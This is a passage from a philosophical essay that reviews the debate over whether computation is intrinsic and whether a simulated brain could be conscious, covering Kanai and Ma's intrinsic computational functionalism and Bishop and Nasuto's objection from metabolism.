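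Lerchner could object that choosing which disturbances to consider is just another way of choosing an alphabet. Ma and Kanai anticipate this and reply that the way we group a system's physical states can lead to false predictions, while the names we give the groups can't. Suppose that the gates in a chip treat everything below 1 volt alike and everything above 4 volts alike. An engineer can call the high voltages "0" and the low ones "1" without making a false prediction. But an engineer who groups 0.5 volts with 5 volts will wrongly expect the next gate to respond to both in the same way.

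This shows that some groupings are mistaken, but it can leave more than one. Shagrir's device with three voltages, for example, has two that never fail. To choose a level of detail, Ma and Kanai suggest measures such as *effective information*, which is higher when knowing a system's present state after an intervention tells us more about its next state. They admit that different measures can lead to different levels, that the right measure depends on what consciousness is, and that someone must first decide where the system ends and which variables to study. The structure we examine therefore depends partly on an observer's theory, although the theory doesn't create that structure.

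They conclude that computation is defined without an interpreter, at least once we have settled these choices. They leave open whether any computation is sufficient for a mind.

### When would a simulation count?

The companion paper, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026), addresses the objection that a simulated brain is no more conscious than simulated water is wet. It distinguishes several relations that "simulation" can cover. A system *externally simulates* another when somebody interprets its states as standing for the other's. It *implements* a computation when its transitions match the computation's over the whole range of inputs and disturbances, and it *intrinsically realizes* the computation when the matched states are also real causal divisions in the system. A *duplicate* also copies the material. Kanai and Ma think consciousness,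 if it is computational, requires intrinsic realization but not duplication.

Their toy example has two variables, *x* and *y*, each 0 or 1, and an input *u*. At every step, *x* takes the old value of *y*, and *y* becomes 1 if the old *x* and *u* differ and 0 if they are the same. The output is *x*. If both variables start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 0, 0, the outputs are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. The table below compares four devices that all produce this sequence. The last column shows the outputs if we directly set *y* to 0 after the first step.

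| Device | What holds *y* | Outputs after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Two registers, rewritten at each step | One lasting part | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Circuit with new parts for each step | A different part each time | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Table of outputs for every series of inputs | Nothing | There is no *y* to change |
| Replay of this one sequence | Nothing | There is no *y* to change |

Someone who looked only at outputs could not distinguish the first three for any input. Kanai and Ma distinguish them by what happens inside. The table and the replay lack the structure altogether. The circuit with new parts comes closer, but to hold *y* at 0 for the whole run we would have to interfere with many parts instead of one, so its structure differs from that of the registers. Kanai and Ma leave open whether this difference matters for consciousness.

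If it does matter, then how a clerk writes out the adding machine's steps matters too. A clerk who rubs out each configuration on a blackboard and writes the next in the same place has one lasting region for each cell of the tape, but a clerk who writes each configuration on a new line of a sheet of paper does not. It would be strange if only the first clerk's calculation could be part of a mind, because every mark depends on the earlier ones in the same way in both. The virtual memory that worried Chalmers raises the same problem.

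The paper's main theorem is that if a property such as consciousness depends only on a system's intrinsic causal and computational organisation, any system that realizes the same organisation has the same property, even if people call it a simulation. Kanai and Ma point out that this follows almost immediately from their definitions. The theorem shows that "it's only a simulation" is not a complete argument. Somebody who denies that a simulated brain could be conscious has to reject the assumption that consciousness depends only on this organisation, or say which part of the organisation is missing. The theorem does not show that consciousness depends on such organisation, that every simulation has it, or that today's computers do.

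### The reply from metabolism

Bishop and Nasuto defend Lerchner and try to say what is missing. They trace his claims through Searle and others to Alfred Korzybski's remark that a map is not the territory, and they argue that mechanistic accounts of computation have the same problem. For example, evolution may give a mechanism a function, but that doesn't determine which of the mechanism's states are symbols. They also respond to an early version of intrinsic computational functionalism, quoting Kanai's slogan, "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not." They cite a manuscript in preparation and a thread that Kanai posted online, not the June papers.

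They agree with Kanai that a system's causal organisation is intrinsic and does not depend on observers. But they object that "the right organisation" describes a type of system, and types are abstract, so somebody still has to determine which systems belong to the type.

This objection proves too much, because "heavier than a kilogram" also describes a type, and a brick belongs to it whether or not anybody weighs the brick. The objection also applies to Bishop and Nasuto's own view that consciousness depends on self-maintaining metabolic organisation, which is a type that includes bacteria, mice and people. They say that they identify each instance of consciousness with a particular physical process, and not one type with another. But they still have to say which processes are "the relevant" ones, and they do so by describing a type. The June papers explain how a grouping of physical states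 can be wrong in a way that a name can't, which is a better answer than Bishop and Nasuto consider.

Their other, more serious objection is that two systems might share a causal organisation although only one is alive. A living thing has to keep producing its own parts or it dies, so what happens matters to it, whereas nothing matters to a machine that copies its pattern of activity. As evidence that living tissue isn't enough by itself, they describe a robot that Nasuto and colleagues built, which was controlled by a network of cultured rat neurons and showed no sign of understanding or agency. They put this down to the lack of a whole, self-maintaining body, but a small culture in a dish also lacks most of a rat's brain, so we can't tell from the robot which absence matters.

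Kanai and Ma answer biological objections in general by arguing that if metabolism is essential to consciousness, it belongs in the organisation that a simulation must realize, and an ordinary digital simulation will fail. A living brain deprived of oxygen stops working within minutes, while a computer simulating it carries on, and Kanai and Ma's framework can represent this as a different response to an intervention. Bishop and Nasuto's two systems share a causal organisation only if we leave such interventions out. Kanai and Ma still want to know what metabolism does that makes it necessary for experience.

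Bishop and Nasuto answer by drawing on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. In an organism, the activity of the whole produces and maintains every part. Rosen called this property *closure to efficient causation*. Bishop and Nasuto cite a proof by his student Aloisius Louie that a system either has this closure or lacks it, and that adding more machinery cannot produce it. They take this to explain why nothing is ever at stake for a computer.

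Even if the proof is correct, it is a result about life. A bacterium has the closure, but few people think it feels pain. A patient under anaesthetic also has it, and keeps metabolising throughout surgery. Closure therefore can't explain why the patient feels nothing during the operation and wakes up in pain afterwards. Something else about the patient must change, and changes in how brain cells affect one another are an obvious candidate. Bishop and Nasuto could say that those changes matter only in a living body. That may be true, but causal organisation would still be part of the explanation.

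They conclude that computation depends on an observer and is neither necessary nor sufficient for a mind. Yet they grant that the causal organisation is real, and Ma and Kanai grant that some readers will want to reserve the word "computation" for symbols that somebody interprets. Both sides accept the causal organisation, so their dispute about whether computation exists without an observer is largely about what to call it. They still disagree about whether this organisation could be enough for a mind.

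Computation might also be necessary for consciousness without being enough. Bishop and Nasuto discuss a comparison by the philosopher Ron Chrisley. Driving a McLaren isn't enough to win a Grand Prix, which also takes skill and a good pit crew, but the car may still be essential to winning a particular race. Computation might contribute to consciousness in the same way. Bishop and Nasuto reply that the physical car wins the race and the label "McLaren" adds nothing. Their reply works if computation is only a label, but if it includes the causal organisation that they agree is intrinsic, removing it is more like removing the car's engine than its label.
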